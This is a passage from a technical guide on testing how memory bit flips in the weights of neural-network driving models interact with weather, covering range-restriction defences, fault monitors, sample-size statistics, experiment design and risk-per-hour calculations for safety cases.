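*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* found that, for corrupted weights in three image classifiers, replacing out-of-range values with 0 works much better than clipping them to the bound. It reduced the share of wrong answers more than 50-fold, to about 1% or less. This is probably because the error spreads over the whole image, so clipping can leave large areas stuck at the maximum, while zeros remove the signal. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) also replaces suspiciously large values with 0.

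Schmedding and colleagues used the original version of Ranger, which clips to the bound, on the four corrupted LBC models described earlier.

| Layer with the fault | Accidents without Ranger | Accidents with Ranger | Lane invasions without Ranger | Lane invasions with Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 91% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% | 53.3% | 32.7% |

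Ranger prevented every accident from the faults in layers 10 and 30 but hardly any from those in layers 37 and 38. The drop from 84.7% to 78.4% could be due to chance if each group had fewer than about 300 runs, and Schmedding and colleagues do not give the number.

Clipping fails near the output because few or no later layers remain to dilute the error. Schmedding and colleagues explain that the bound itself becomes the output, which can be far from the correct value. Suppose the last layer gives the path's sideways position, which ranged from −3 to 3 metres in fault-free runs. If the correct position is 0.2 metres and a fault produces a huge number, Ranger changes it to 3 metres, which is in the next lane. In LBC, clipping could make a whole heat map uniform, which would put the waypoint infinitely far ahead.

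Chen, Li and Pattabiraman left the last layer out of their tests for a similar reason and suggested duplicating it instead. For LBC this would need little memory, since three copies of all the weights in the command branches would take up only 15 kilobytes.

### Bounds learned under cloud

Schmedding and colleagues learned Ranger's bounds for LBC from fault-free drives in cloudy weather, then tested them in rain, at sunset and on wet roads. Ranger helped in every condition. They call the improvement significant only for cloudy weather, so the benefit may have been smaller in the other conditions. They compared only faulty models, so their results cannot show whether the bounds disturbed normal driving in the rain.

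New conditions can produce valid values that the network never reached in the fault-free runs. Suppose the highest value under cloud was 6, but headlights on a wet road produce a valid 9. A bound of 6 would cut the 9 to 6 even when there is no fault. A bound of 12 would let the 9 through, but it would also let through any faulty value up to 12, and Ranger would replace larger values with 12 instead of 6.

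Chen, Li and Pattabiraman measured this trade-off on a retrained version of Dave. They compared bounds that covered all the values in the sample with bounds that covered 99.9%, 99% or 98% of them.

| Share of values within the bounds | Average steering error without faults | Root mean square error without faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.65° | 6.07° |
| 99.9% | 2.88° | 8.57° |
| 99% | 4.08° | 12.37° |
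| 98% | 4.88° | 13.94° |

Tightening the bounds from 100% to 99.9% cut the share of faults that turned the steering by more than 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman call the loss of accuracy marginal. The average error rose by only 9%, but the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors, rose by 41%. Most of the added error must therefore have been in a small share of the images, and unfamiliar weather could make such images more common.

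With the loosest bounds, valid values rarely go out of range on familiar kinds of images. In one image classifier, this happened in five of 50,000 cases. The test images were ordinary photographs from the same collection as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would happen in fog or darkness.

Replacing out-of-range values with 0 protects best against corrupted weights, but it could do the most harm in weather that the bounds do not cover. In the wet-road example, clipping would reduce the valid 9 to 6, but this method would change it to 0. When Chen, Li and Pattabiraman tried this method on the same classifier, the classifier got three of five images wrong. Five images are very few, and *Towards a Safety Case* had no such problem because its bounds covered every value in the fault-free tests.

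Bounds can often be loosened considerably with little loss of protection. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) found in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* that noise, blur and low contrast typically shift many of a network's values slightly, whereas harmful memory faults make a few values enormous. A bound ten times looser would still catch a value of 10^37. Sign flips and flips in 8-bit weights often produce values within even tight bounds, so loosening the bounds makes little difference to them. It matters most for errors of intermediate size, which are more common with 16-bit weights that have only five exponent bits.

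Geissler and colleagues used this difference to build a monitor that distinguishes memory faults from poor images. It adds up the values in each of a layer's outputs and compares the spread of these sums with the spread in fault-free runs. In tests on five networks, some trained on driving images, the monitor caught at least 98% of harmful errors. Checking two or three layers worked nearly as well as checking all of them, and the monitor added as little as 0.3% to the computing time.

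False alarms could still be a problem. The monitor wrongly reported each type of fault in 0.2% to 0.4% of the cases without that fault. At 20 images a second, that would mean a false alarm every 12 to 25 seconds. A car could respond only to alarms that persist, because a corrupted weight stays corrupted. But fog persists too, so a lasting alarm could have either cause. Geissler and colleagues tested memory faults and poor images separately, so it is unclear how well the monitor would recognise a corrupted weight in fog.

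Another option is to fix the bound before training. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, built an image classifier whose activation layers never output more than 6. The network learns to work within this limit, so new weather cannot produce a valid activation above it. The researchers also corrupted values during training to teach the network to tolerate errors.

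These changes cut the share of simulated processor faults that led to a wrong answer from 10.65% to 0.10% with ten classes of images, and from 10.5% to 1.8% with 100 classes. Accuracy without faults fell by about one percentage point in the ten-class test. The benefit was smaller when Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed real graphics processors to neutrons. There, the changes reduced wrong answers by 16% to 72%, depending on the processor and whether error-correcting code (ECC) was on. The researchers aimed the beam away from the main memory, so the test did not cover weights corrupted there, and they did not test driving or bad weather.

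### Alerts and handover to the driver

If a wrong path gets past these protections, the steering controller may correct it, as it mostly did in the slow lane-centring tests. Otherwise, the car has to detect that the path is wrong. OpenPilot has several checks that alert the driver and hand back control. The table shows how often these checks were triggered in the 2024 tests by Schmedding and colleagues.

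| | No fault | Random weights | Top 500 weights | Top 50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner could not find a workable path | 0% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Steering reached its limit | 0% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Communication error | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| All handovers to the driver | 0% | 21.4% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Hazards | 0% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 22.7% |

Planner alerts were five times as common with faults in random weights as with faults in the 50 highest-ranked weights, although the latter caused nearly nine times as many hazards. Schmedding and colleagues conclude that faults in influential weights are harder for the safety checks to detect.

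The planner raises an alert only when it cannot find steering and speed commands that work, so it can miss an error that looks plausible, such as a path that curves smoothly into the next lane. Faults in influential weights may produce more of these errors. Steering alerts doubled, which fits this explanation because these alerts mean the car was already swerving sharply. The network's outputs in those runs would show whether the explanation is correct.

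The three alerts also do not account for all the handovers. With faults in the top 50 weights, they add up to about 8% of runs, but the driver had to take over in 18.3%. Schmedding and colleagues do not explain the difference.

A handover helps only if the driver has enough time to react. The random faults in the 2024 tests usually left the driver several seconds, but the steering faults in the 2026 OpenPilot tests often caused a hazard before a driver could have reacted. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the 2026 tests, warn that weight faults can also delay or suppress hazard warnings, though they do not report how often this happened.

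The alerts have the same weakness as Ranger's bounds, because their published rates come from a single curved road in cloudy weather. The fault-free model never triggered an alert there, but it might in heavy rain, and drivers who get frequent false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Comparing the path with lane lines from a separate network could catch plausible errors that the planner accepts, but in fog the two networks' outputs might differ even without a fault.

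## How to design a test that combines faults with operating conditions

Researchers have not yet tested a driving model with the same corrupted weights in several operating conditions with enough fault-free runs in each to show whether rain or darkness makes a fault more dangerous. A team could do this with existing tools, but it would first have to decide what it wants to learn, because that determines which faults to test and how many drives to run.

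### Average danger or worst case

A team should choose weights and bits at random to find out how dangerous an accidental bit flip is. If it wants to know how much damage a fault can do, for example when preparing for an attack, it should search for the most harmful bits.

The percentages from these two kinds of test cannot be compared. In the 2024 OpenPilot tests, the 2.6% hazard rate for random faults estimates how often an accidental fault would cause a hazard. The 22.7% rate for the 50 highest-ranked weights mainly measures how well the ranking finds harmful weights, and it would be different if the researchers had tested the top 20 or 200. A better summary of a search is the number of different dangerous faults it finds and the computing time it needs.

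A fault can also reach the top of a ranking partly by luck, because it happened to do unusual damage on the images used in the search. The team should therefore measure its effect using roads and traffic that were not part of the search.

For both kinds of test, a team should carefully log every run, including the weight, the bits, the values before and after the flip, and the moment of injection. Zhao and colleagues, who searched for bits by their effect on OpenPilot's planned path, withdrew their paper on 20 April 2026, saying that inconsistencies in the fault-injection protocol and the timing analysis may have led to incorrect conclusions. Until they publish a corrected version, their hazard rates are not reliable evidence.

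### How many random faults to test

Most researchers calculate the number of faults with a formula usually credited to *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper by Leveugle and colleagues:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here n is the number of faults to test, N the number of possible faults, e the margin of error and p the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. If p is unknown, researchers set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

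For the 681 million possible single flips in LBC, a margin of error of three percentage points requires testing 1,067 faults, and a margin of one point requires 9,604. The size of the network has little effect on the number of faults needed. In their 2025 study of Tiny YOLO, Ruospo and colleagues needed 7,128 faults for a layer with about 28,000 possible faults and 9,604 for one with 302 million.

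A sample of 1,000 faults therefore has a margin of about three points. That is precise enough if around 40% of faults cause a hazard, but too imprecise if the rate is 0.2%. The margin shrinks to about 0.3 points at that rate, which is still more than the rate itself. The team would expect two hazards in 1,000 faults and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. If it did see two, the true rate could be from 0.02% to 0.7%.

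When hazards are rare, the precision of the estimated hazard rate depends on how many hazards the team observes. The relative margin of error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of that number, so 100 hazards give an estimate accurate to within about 20%. If 0.2% of faults cause a hazard, the team needs to test about 50,000 faults to observe that many.

Entering a small p without also reducing e makes the test less likely to find a hazard, because the formula then gives too few faults. With p = 0.002 and a margin e of one percentage point, it gives 77 faults, and a test of that size would have an 86% chance of finding no hazards.

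In *SENTRY*, Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026) used a safer version of this shortcut on vision transformers, a type of image-processing network. They first measured the failure rate of the whole network, then used it as p to calculate the sample size for each layer. With a rate of 3%, a margin of one point and 99% confidence, a large layer needs about 1,900 faults instead of 16,600. But if the true rate in one layer were 20%, the margin there would be 2.3 points instead of one. Bhaduri and colleagues recalculate the margin after the test, which would reveal the increase.

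A test with no hazards still gives an upper limit. If each fault has a probability p of causing a hazard, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives:

upper limit for p ≈ 3 / n

If 1,000 random faults cause no hazard, the team can be 95% confident that the hazard rate is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take 30,000 faults without a hazard. These limits depend on the number of different faults tested, so driving ten faults 100 times each does not give the same limit as driving 1,000 faults once each.

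### Sampling by layer and bit

A random sample of faults gives an overall rate but is a poor way to compare parts of the network. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues showed this with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023). They first tested all 17.2 million possible faults, which took 37 days, so they knew the correct answer. For a one-point margin of error at 99% confidence, the sample-size formula gives a random sample of 16,625 faults, only 27 of which fell in the first layer. The average margin for a single layer was 1.57 points, above the one-point target.

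The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the team draws a separate sample from each group of similar faults, such as those at one bit position in one layer. Applying the formula to every group with p = 0.5 required 4.9 million faults, more than a quarter of the total. The researchers then estimated p for each bit from how much flipping it would change the stored weights, which reduced the number to 207,837, with an average margin of 0.08 points per layer.

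The team then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose it tests 500 flips of the top exponent bit and 500 flips of other bits in a 32-bit network. The first group produces 200 hazards (40%) and the second produces one (0.2%). Simply adding them up gives 201 hazards in 1,000 runs, or 20.1%. But only one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so the rate for a random flip is:

1/32 × 40% + 31/32 × 0.2% ≈ 1.4%

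Most of the uncertainty now comes from the second group, where one hazard in 500 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 1.1%. Most further tests should go there, even though the first group produces far more hazards.

The same correction is needed if the software picks a layer first and then a weight within it. Bhaduri and colleagues describe choosing a block of weights at random, then one weight from that block. In their smaller network, a normalisation layer, which rescales values, has blocks of 192 weights, while a block in one of the large layers has 147,456. Each weight in the small block is therefore 768 times as likely to be picked as one in the large block. They found that normalisation layers were especially vulnerable, so without weighting, their overall failure rate of 3% may overestimate how often a random memory fault causes a failure.

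*TreeFI* also groups weights by their value. The method sorts each layer's weights into ranges in which a flip causes a similar change, which doesn't require running the network. It then divides up the tests as follows:

number of tests in a group ∝ share of all faults × √(r × (1 − r))

Here r is a score between 0 and 1 for how risky the faults in the group are likely to be. Larger groups and groups with less predictable outcomes get more tests. For weight faults in three image classifiers, this method required 6.4 to 17.9 times fewer tests than an earlier stratified method, and the average differences between the two methods' estimates were below 0.03 percentage points.

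The score depends on how much the number changes, not on what the car does, and a group with a score near zero gets hardly any tests. However, a small change in a weight near the output of a driving model might still move the car's path by half a metre. A minimum number of tests per group would guard against missing such faults.

Driving tests also need coarser groups. LBC has 40 convolutional layers in the 2024 count, so a separate group for each layer and bit position would mean 1,280 groups, and testing even ten faults in each would take 12,800 drives per condition. Combining five groups of layers with four groups of bits (sign, top exponent bit, other exponent bits and fraction) would give only 20 groups.

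### The same faults in every condition

The team should list the faults before the first drive and test every one of them in every condition. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes PyTorchALFI, a tool that generates all the faults in advance and saves them in a file for later experiments. It can also run the fault-free, faulty and protected versions of a network side by side on the same images.

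Users of the tool can change the fault for every image, for every batch, or only after a full pass through the data. The example script from Gräfe and colleagues changes it for every image, which suits brief calculation errors. For a corrupted weight, the fault has to stay the same for the whole drive.

Testing the same faults in each condition makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose a team tests 1,000 faults in dry weather and again in rain. Twenty cause a hazard in both, four only in dry weather and 16 only in rain, so the totals are 24 in dry weather and 36 in rain. If the team had used different faults in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). With the same faults, the team can leave out those with the same outcome in both conditions and compare 16 with four, which is much stronger evidence that the hazard rates differ (p ≈ 0.01).

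The team also needs fault-free runs in every condition, with the same starting positions and random seeds as the faulty runs, to separate the effect of the faults from that of the rain. A seed fixes the simulator's random choices, such as where other vehicles appear. The runs match exactly only at the start, since other drivers may react differently once the faulty car takes another path. The team should also repeat some fault-free runs with the same seed, because some simulators can produce different drives from the same seed.

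A standard correction for repeated runs of the same fault is:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per fault, and ρ measures how similar those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, testing 100 faults with 20 runs each is equivalent to about 190 independent runs. Testing 1,000 faults with two runs each takes the same time and is equivalent to about 1,330.

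The number of drives grows quickly with the number of conditions. A test of rain might have four conditions: a dry road in clear weather, rain in the camera image only, a slippery road only, and both. Testing 600 faults from two starting situations each under all four conditions would take 4,800 drives. Another 500 fault-free drives per condition would bring the total to 6,800. At 13.3 seconds per drive, the average in the lane-centring simulations of Hegde and colleagues, this would take about 25 hours on one workstation.

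### Measuring an interaction

As a formula, the interaction between a fault and rain is a difference between two differences in the hazard rate:

interaction = (faulty in rain − fault-free in rain) − (faulty in dry − fault-free in dry)

Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether the team subtracts the rates or divides them, as in this invented example.

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards without the fault | 1% | 4% |
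| Hazards with the fault | 3% | 12% |
| Difference | 2 points | 8 points |
| Ratio | 3 | 3 |

The fault raises the hazard rate by six percentage points more in rain than without it, so there is an interaction on the additive scale. There is no interaction on the ratio scale, because the fault triples the hazard rate in both conditions.

Both calculations are correct. The additive scale is more useful for deciding whether a car with a possible memory fault should drive in the rain, because it gives the number of extra hazards, 80 per 1,000 drives in the rain and 20 per 1,000 in the dry. The ratio is more useful for checking whether the fault and the rain act independently. A team should choose its main scale before it sees the results and publish all four rates, so that readers can calculate the result on the other scale.

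### How many drives a comparison needs

The number of drives should be large enough to make the test likely to detect a real difference. This likelihood is the test's power, and a common target is 80%. For two hazard rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent runs in each condition is:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. In the lane-centring study, the car left its lane twice in daylight and nine times in rain, probably out of 3,000 runs in each condition. If the true rates were 0.07% and 0.3%, a new test would need about 5,300 runs per condition to detect the difference. At 13.3 seconds per run, testing both conditions would take about 39 hours.

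Even 5,300 runs may be too few, because a difference that stands out in a small test is often larger than the real one. If the true rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, the team would need about 23,500 runs per condition.

Detecting an interaction takes more runs than a simple comparison because all four rates are uncertain. In the example with rates of 1%, 4%, 3% and 12%, about 130 runs per condition can show that the faulty model does worse in the rain. Detecting an additive interaction of six points takes about 400 runs for each of the four rates, or 1,600 in total. The 6,800-drive plan could detect an effect of that size, but not a difference between 0.07% and 0.3%.

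When hazards are very rare, the team can also measure how close each run came to one, for example by recording the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. If that distance typically varies by 20 centimetres between runs, about 250 runs per condition are enough to detect an average shift of five centimetres. But a few extreme runs may barely change the average, so the team should still count hazards.

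### Screening on still images

The two-step method of Hegde and colleagues saves time, because testing a fault on three still images took about one second of computing, compared with 13.3 seconds for a drive. But a team comparing operating conditions should use the same list of faults for the drives in every condition.

Instead, it can combine its lists of the 1,000 worst faults each for daylight, night and rain, and drive every fault on the combined list in all three conditions. With up to 3,000 faults on that list, this takes at most 9,000 drives for one road, or about 33 hours.

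The team also has to check more discarded faults than the 200 low-impact ones that Hegde and colleagues tested. Even if none of 200 causes a hazard, the team can only conclude from the 3/n rule that the hazard rate among discarded faults is probably below 1.5%. In a network with 7.94 million candidate faults, that could still mean up to about 119,000 dangerous ones. If the team checked 3,000 at random and found no hazards, the limit would fall to about 7,900. Screening can therefore find dangerous faults efficiently, but the precision of the overall hazard estimate depends mostly on how many discarded faults the team checks.

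### Where to introduce the fault

A test can introduce errors at several levels, from the stored weights to the chip itself.

| Where the fault goes | What it represents | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | A memory fault that lasts for the drive | Assumes that ECC has not corrected or stopped it |
| Neuron outputs | A wrong intermediate result | Skips any masking before that point |
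| Processor registers | An error during a calculation | Does not cover weights corrupted in memory |
| Simulated circuits | A fault at a known place in the chip | Far too slow for whole drives |
| Real chip in a particle beam | Real radiation faults | Expensive, with little control over which bits flip |

The best starting point for testing memory faults is to corrupt the stored weights. PyTorchFI, on which PyTorchALFI builds, can change either weights or neuron outputs. When Piazzesi and colleagues used it on LBC, corrupted neuron outputs did far more harm than corrupted weights. TensorFI does a similar job for networks written in TensorFlow. Its first version could change only intermediate results, but a later one can also change weights. LLFI flips bits in the registers of ordinary processors, and NVBitFI does the same for graphics processors.

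In their 2021 comparison of methods, Ruospo and colleagues rated radiation tests as the most realistic and the most expensive. They rated circuit simulation as more realistic than changing values in software, but a simulation can take 25 minutes to process one image with a network of only seven layers. At that speed, simulating a 23-second drive with 20 images a second would take eight days.

Software injection has been rated as less realistic because a changed value may not match what a hardware fault would do. This matters less for weights, since the network calculates with the same wrong number whether software or radiation changed it. But the software has to flip bits in the format the car uses. A test on 32-bit weights reveals little about a car that stores them as 8-bit integers.

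Sensor faults need different tools. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released a toolkit with 94 ways to corrupt camera, LiDAR and radar data, each at four levels of severity. It can repeat the same sequence of faulty images and labels every image with the fault applied, which would make it easy to combine a dirty lens with a corrupted weight. They demonstrated it on recorded data, so a closed-loop test would need a connection to a simulator. They also count fog and rain as sensor faults, but a team testing interactions has to treat them as operating conditions, or it will have no fault-free runs in fog.

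### Generating fault tests with a language model

Writing the test scenarios can take as long as running them. *FaultGene*, from October 2026, describes a language model that does part of this work. The model takes a driving scenario written in Scenic and a description of a fault, including its type, severity and starting time, and writes a new scenario with that fault. The developers trained it on 600 combinations of scenario and fault and tested it on 200 others.

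For a modular driving system, 96% of the new scenarios compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89% were usable. Without the extra training, about 55% were usable. The developers estimate that preparing one type of fault takes ten minutes instead of 12 hours, which is 72 times faster. But each run on their hardware takes 12 minutes including set-up, so the total time for 20 fault types and 1,000 runs falls only from 440 hours to 203. For 10,000 runs, the total time would fall by about 11%.

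A study of weight faults would save even less, because it needs only one scenario per condition, and a short script can change the weight before each drive. Hardware time is the bigger obstacle, since the plan with 6,800 drives would take 57 days on one such test rig. A team would do better to run most drives in simulation and repeat a small selection on hardware.

The hardware tests that *FaultGene* used as a reference show how much a fault's effect can depend on the manoeuvre. In one set, the driving system ran on an NVIDIA Jetson computer and lost a share of its camera images. The table shows how often it completed each manoeuvre.

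| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

As the loss rose from 1% to 10%, the success rate fell by about five percentage points when following a vehicle and by 42 when overtaking. The difference between these drops, about 37 points, is the interaction on the additive scale. On the ratio scale the two manoeuvres look similar, because the failure rate rose about 14-fold for following and 16-fold for overtaking. But the ratio for following is very uncertain. All the percentages are consistent with 240 runs per result, which would mean that the starting failure rate of 0.4% for following comes from a single failure.

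At 10% loss, the generated tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order as the reference tests, but their success rate for overtaking was 62.3%, nearly eight percentage points higher. They therefore seem better suited to finding the most vulnerable manoeuvre than to measuring how often it fails.

When the developers flipped bits in processor registers instead, faults in the control software generally did the most harm and faults in perception the least. Control faults were particularly harmful in sharp turns, and planning faults during overtaking. None of these comparisons varied the weather.

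The model's training also limits its use for estimating average danger. The developers revised each training scenario until the fault visibly affected safety, sometimes by changing the fault's timing or making it more severe. The model may therefore have learned to write scenarios in which faults do harm, which helps in a search for the worst cases but would exaggerate the hazard rate of a random fault. The model could also move a vehicle or change the timing between the dry and rainy versions of a scenario. A team comparing weather conditions can avoid this by writing the scenario once and changing only the weather settings and road grip.

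## How to report results and use them in a safety case

A manufacturer that wants approval for a self-driving car has to make a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe enough. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes this argument as a structured account of why the evidence as a whole shows that the vehicle's overall safety is acceptable. Fault-injection results can be part of that evidence only if other engineers can repeat the test and work out which cars, faults and weather the results apply to.

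### What a report needs to include

| Information | Wrong conclusion readers may draw without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and number format | Results for 32-bit weights also apply to 16-bit or 8-bit weights |
| Memory protection assumed | Single flips would be just as dangerous on a computer with working ECC |
| Every fault tested: weight, bits, values before and after, start time | 400 runs tested 400 different faults |
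| How the team chose the faults | The hazard rate for the worst faults is also the rate for random ones |
| Conditions and their simulator settings, including road grip | A test with rain in the camera image also covers a slippery road |
| Fault-free results in each condition | The fault caused all the extra hazards in the rain |
| Number of faults, runs per fault and length of each run | A count of nine hazards is enough to give a rate |
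| Hazard limits in metres, seconds or degrees | A "strong" disturbance is equally large on every road |
| Confidence intervals | A test without hazards proves that the faults are harmless |
| Masked faults, detected faults and crashes | Every fault that caused no hazard had no effect |

Several of these gaps occur in the published driving tests. For example, Hegde and colleagues defined a strong steering disturbance relative to the fault-free drive rather than in degrees.

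The choice of which bits to flip can change a result several-fold. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 32-bit weights. One random flip in a weight led to a wrong answer for 1.8% of images when any bit could flip, but for 8.7% when only the sign and exponent bits could. Flips in the fraction bits caused no wrong answers, so leaving them out saves time. But taking 8.7% as the rate for random memory faults would overestimate it nearly fivefold. The sign and exponent make up nine of the 32 bits, so multiplying 8.7% by 9/32 gives a better estimate of about 2.4%.

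A report should also count detected faults separately. In the same study, ten simultaneous weight faults in another classifier, VGG-16, led to wrong answers for 65% of images. Replacing out-of-range values with 0 cut this to 0.5%. But the network produced infinite or undefined numbers for another 22% of images, which the protection did not reduce. A car can detect such numbers and stop, but a reader who saw only the 0.5% would think the car could almost always keep driving. The number of invalid results also differed slightly between CPUs and GPUs, so a report should name the hardware.

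Suppose a team tests 1,000 faults. Of these, 880 have no effect on the path, the computer detects 50 and stops the model, 65 change the path without causing a hazard, and five cause a hazard. The hazard rate is 0.5% of all faults but 7.1% of the undetected faults that changed the path. Both rates are correct, but readers need all four counts to see how each was calculated.

### From hazard rates to risk per hour

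A hazard rate from a fault test is the chance that a fault causes a hazard once it has occurred. A safety case also needs to take into account how often faults occur and how much time the car spends in each condition:

risk per hour = faults per hour × sum over all conditions of (share of driving time × chance of a hazard)

The fault rate should include only faults that reach the model, not those that ECC corrects or that make the computer stop. The chance of a hazard is the increase that a random fault causes over the fault-free rate in the same condition.

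Suppose there are 10^−7 uncorrected faults per hour, or one in ten million hours. A fault causes a hazard 0.1% of the time on dry roads and 0.5% of the time in rain, and it rains during 10% of driving hours. The risk is:

10^−7 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.005) = 1.4 × 10^−10 hazards per hour

A million cars each driven for an hour a day would have one such hazard about every 20 years. Rain accounts for 36% of the risk but only 10% of the driving time. If the team simply averaged the results of equal numbers of dry and wet tests, it would get a hazard rate of 0.3% and a risk of 3 × 10^−10, more than twice the correct figure.

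The fault rate in this example is plausible but probably high for a small model. The server data described earlier imply about 1.3 × 10^−7 uncorrectable faults per hour for eight memory chips, but many of those faults would affect other data or make the computer stop.

The hazard rates can be even less certain. If the 0.1% came from one hazard in 1,000 tests, the true rate could be from 0.003% to 0.56%. The dry-road part of the risk could then range from 2 × 10^−12 to 5 × 10^−10.

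### Correcting for faults that last

The calculation assumes that each fault affects driving only in the weather in which it arises. But a corrupted weight can stay in memory for the rest of the journey, so a fault that arises on a dry road may still be there when it starts to rain.

Suppose a sixth of the faults that arise in the dry last until it rains. They make up 15% of all faults, so 25% of faults now meet rain at some point and 75% meet only dry roads:

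10^−7 × (0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.005) = 2.0 × 10^−10 hazards per hour

This estimate is 43% higher than the first and assumes that every fault that is dangerous in the dry is also dangerous in the rain. If no fault were dangerous in both, a fault present in both dry and rainy driving would have a 0.6% chance of causing a hazard, and the risk could reach about 2.3 × 10^−10. Testing the same faults in both conditions would show how many are dangerous in both.

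A defective memory cell can bring the fault back after every restart. Nearly all such faults would eventually be present during rain, so if every fault were of this kind, the risk would rise to at least 5 × 10^−10. Frequent checks that find and repair corrupted weights would lower the risk, because few faults would last until the weather changed.

The length of the test runs can matter much more than the change in weather. Suppose the 0.1% comes from runs of 23 seconds, as in the lane-centring study, and a fault lasts for an hour, or about 157 such periods. If one fault in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are always harmless, the chance of a hazard is still 0.1% after an hour. If instead every fault has a 0.1% chance of causing a hazard in each period, the chance over an hour is:

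1 − 0.999^157 ≈ 14.5%

The same calculation for rain gives 54%. The total risk would then be nearly 2 × 10^−8 hazards per hour, about 130 times the first estimate. The true figure is probably between these extremes, since some faults in the driving tests caused a hazard in only some of their runs. A team can narrow the range by testing a random sample of faults for a full hour of driving each, with the weather changing from dry to rain during the drive.

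### A published safety argument for range restriction

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* sets out a safety argument for range restriction, the protection that limits extreme values inside a network. The main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe when soft errors occur. It rests on three others: the system detects critical errors, it reduces their effects, and the errors that remain are no more severe than before. The researchers express the risk as:

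chance of a loss = chance of a fault × ((1 − chance of detection) + (1 − chance of mitigation))

risk = sum over all types of fault of (chance of a loss × severity)

If the system detects 99% of faults and mitigates 99%, the formula counts 2% of faults as losses. With no protection, it counts twice as many losses as there are faults, so it overstates the risk when protection is weak. The formula has no separate term for weather, but a driving team could account for it by treating each combination of a fault and a condition, such as a sign flip in rain, as its own type of fault.

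In tests on three image classifiers, the evidence for detection was strong, as about 99% or more of the wrong answers caused by weight faults came with an out-of-range value. To measure severity, the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images of pedestrians, bicycles, cars and other classes. They counted an error as dangerous if the network mistook a road user for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car. The table shows the results for flips in sign and exponent bits.

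| Protection | Wrong answers, 1 fault | Dangerous errors, 1 fault | Wrong answers, 10 faults | Dangerous errors, 10 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 33.1% | 12.0% |
| Limit values to the bound | 1.0% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Replace values with 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers' standard weight test used 500 sets of faults. Even if none had caused an error, the true share of harmful sets could still be up to about 0.6%, so the zeros do not show that the protection always works.

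The argument also depends on seven stated assumptions, and most of them are harder to meet in a car.

| Assumption | Difficulty for a driving model |
|---|---|
| The network is a trained classifier, and a given set of images represents its operating conditions | A driving model outputs a path, and the images would have to cover all the weather and light it will meet |
| A suitable separate set of images exists for learning the bounds | Bounds learned in dry weather may cut off valid values in rain |
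| The user has defined "sufficiently safe" | The manufacturer needs a measurable limit, such as hazards per hour |
| The chance of a soft error is known | Good data on memory faults in cars are scarce |
| The simulated faults represent real ones | Working ECC would correct the single flips used in many of the tests |
| The number format has eight exponent bits | This excludes 8-bit integers and the 16-bit format in OpenPilot 0.10.3 |
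| A backup system or a repeat of the calculation can deal with invalid results | A repeat gives the same invalid result if the weight is still corrupted |

The last assumption is reasonable for a brief calculation error. For a corrupted weight, the car would have to reload the weights or switch to a backup. The researchers suggest a second classifier or an emergency stop but did not test either. Their results support using range restriction as one part of a safety case, but do not show that a driving model with a corrupted weight is safe in fog or at night.

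### Four standards for faults, weather and AI

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by hardware and software faults, and it requires a safety case (MISRA, *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving*, 2024). ISO 21448 deals with unsafe behaviour in a system without faults, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in fog. Su, Kang and colleagues consider ISO 26262 insufficient on its own for automated driving and describe ISO 21448 as a complement to it (*Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems by Supporting Operation Simulation*, 2023).

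Testing faults and operating conditions separately could miss a corrupted weight that is dangerous only in the rain. A manufacturer might test the fault on a dry road, then test the fault-free model in the rain, and find no hazard in either test.

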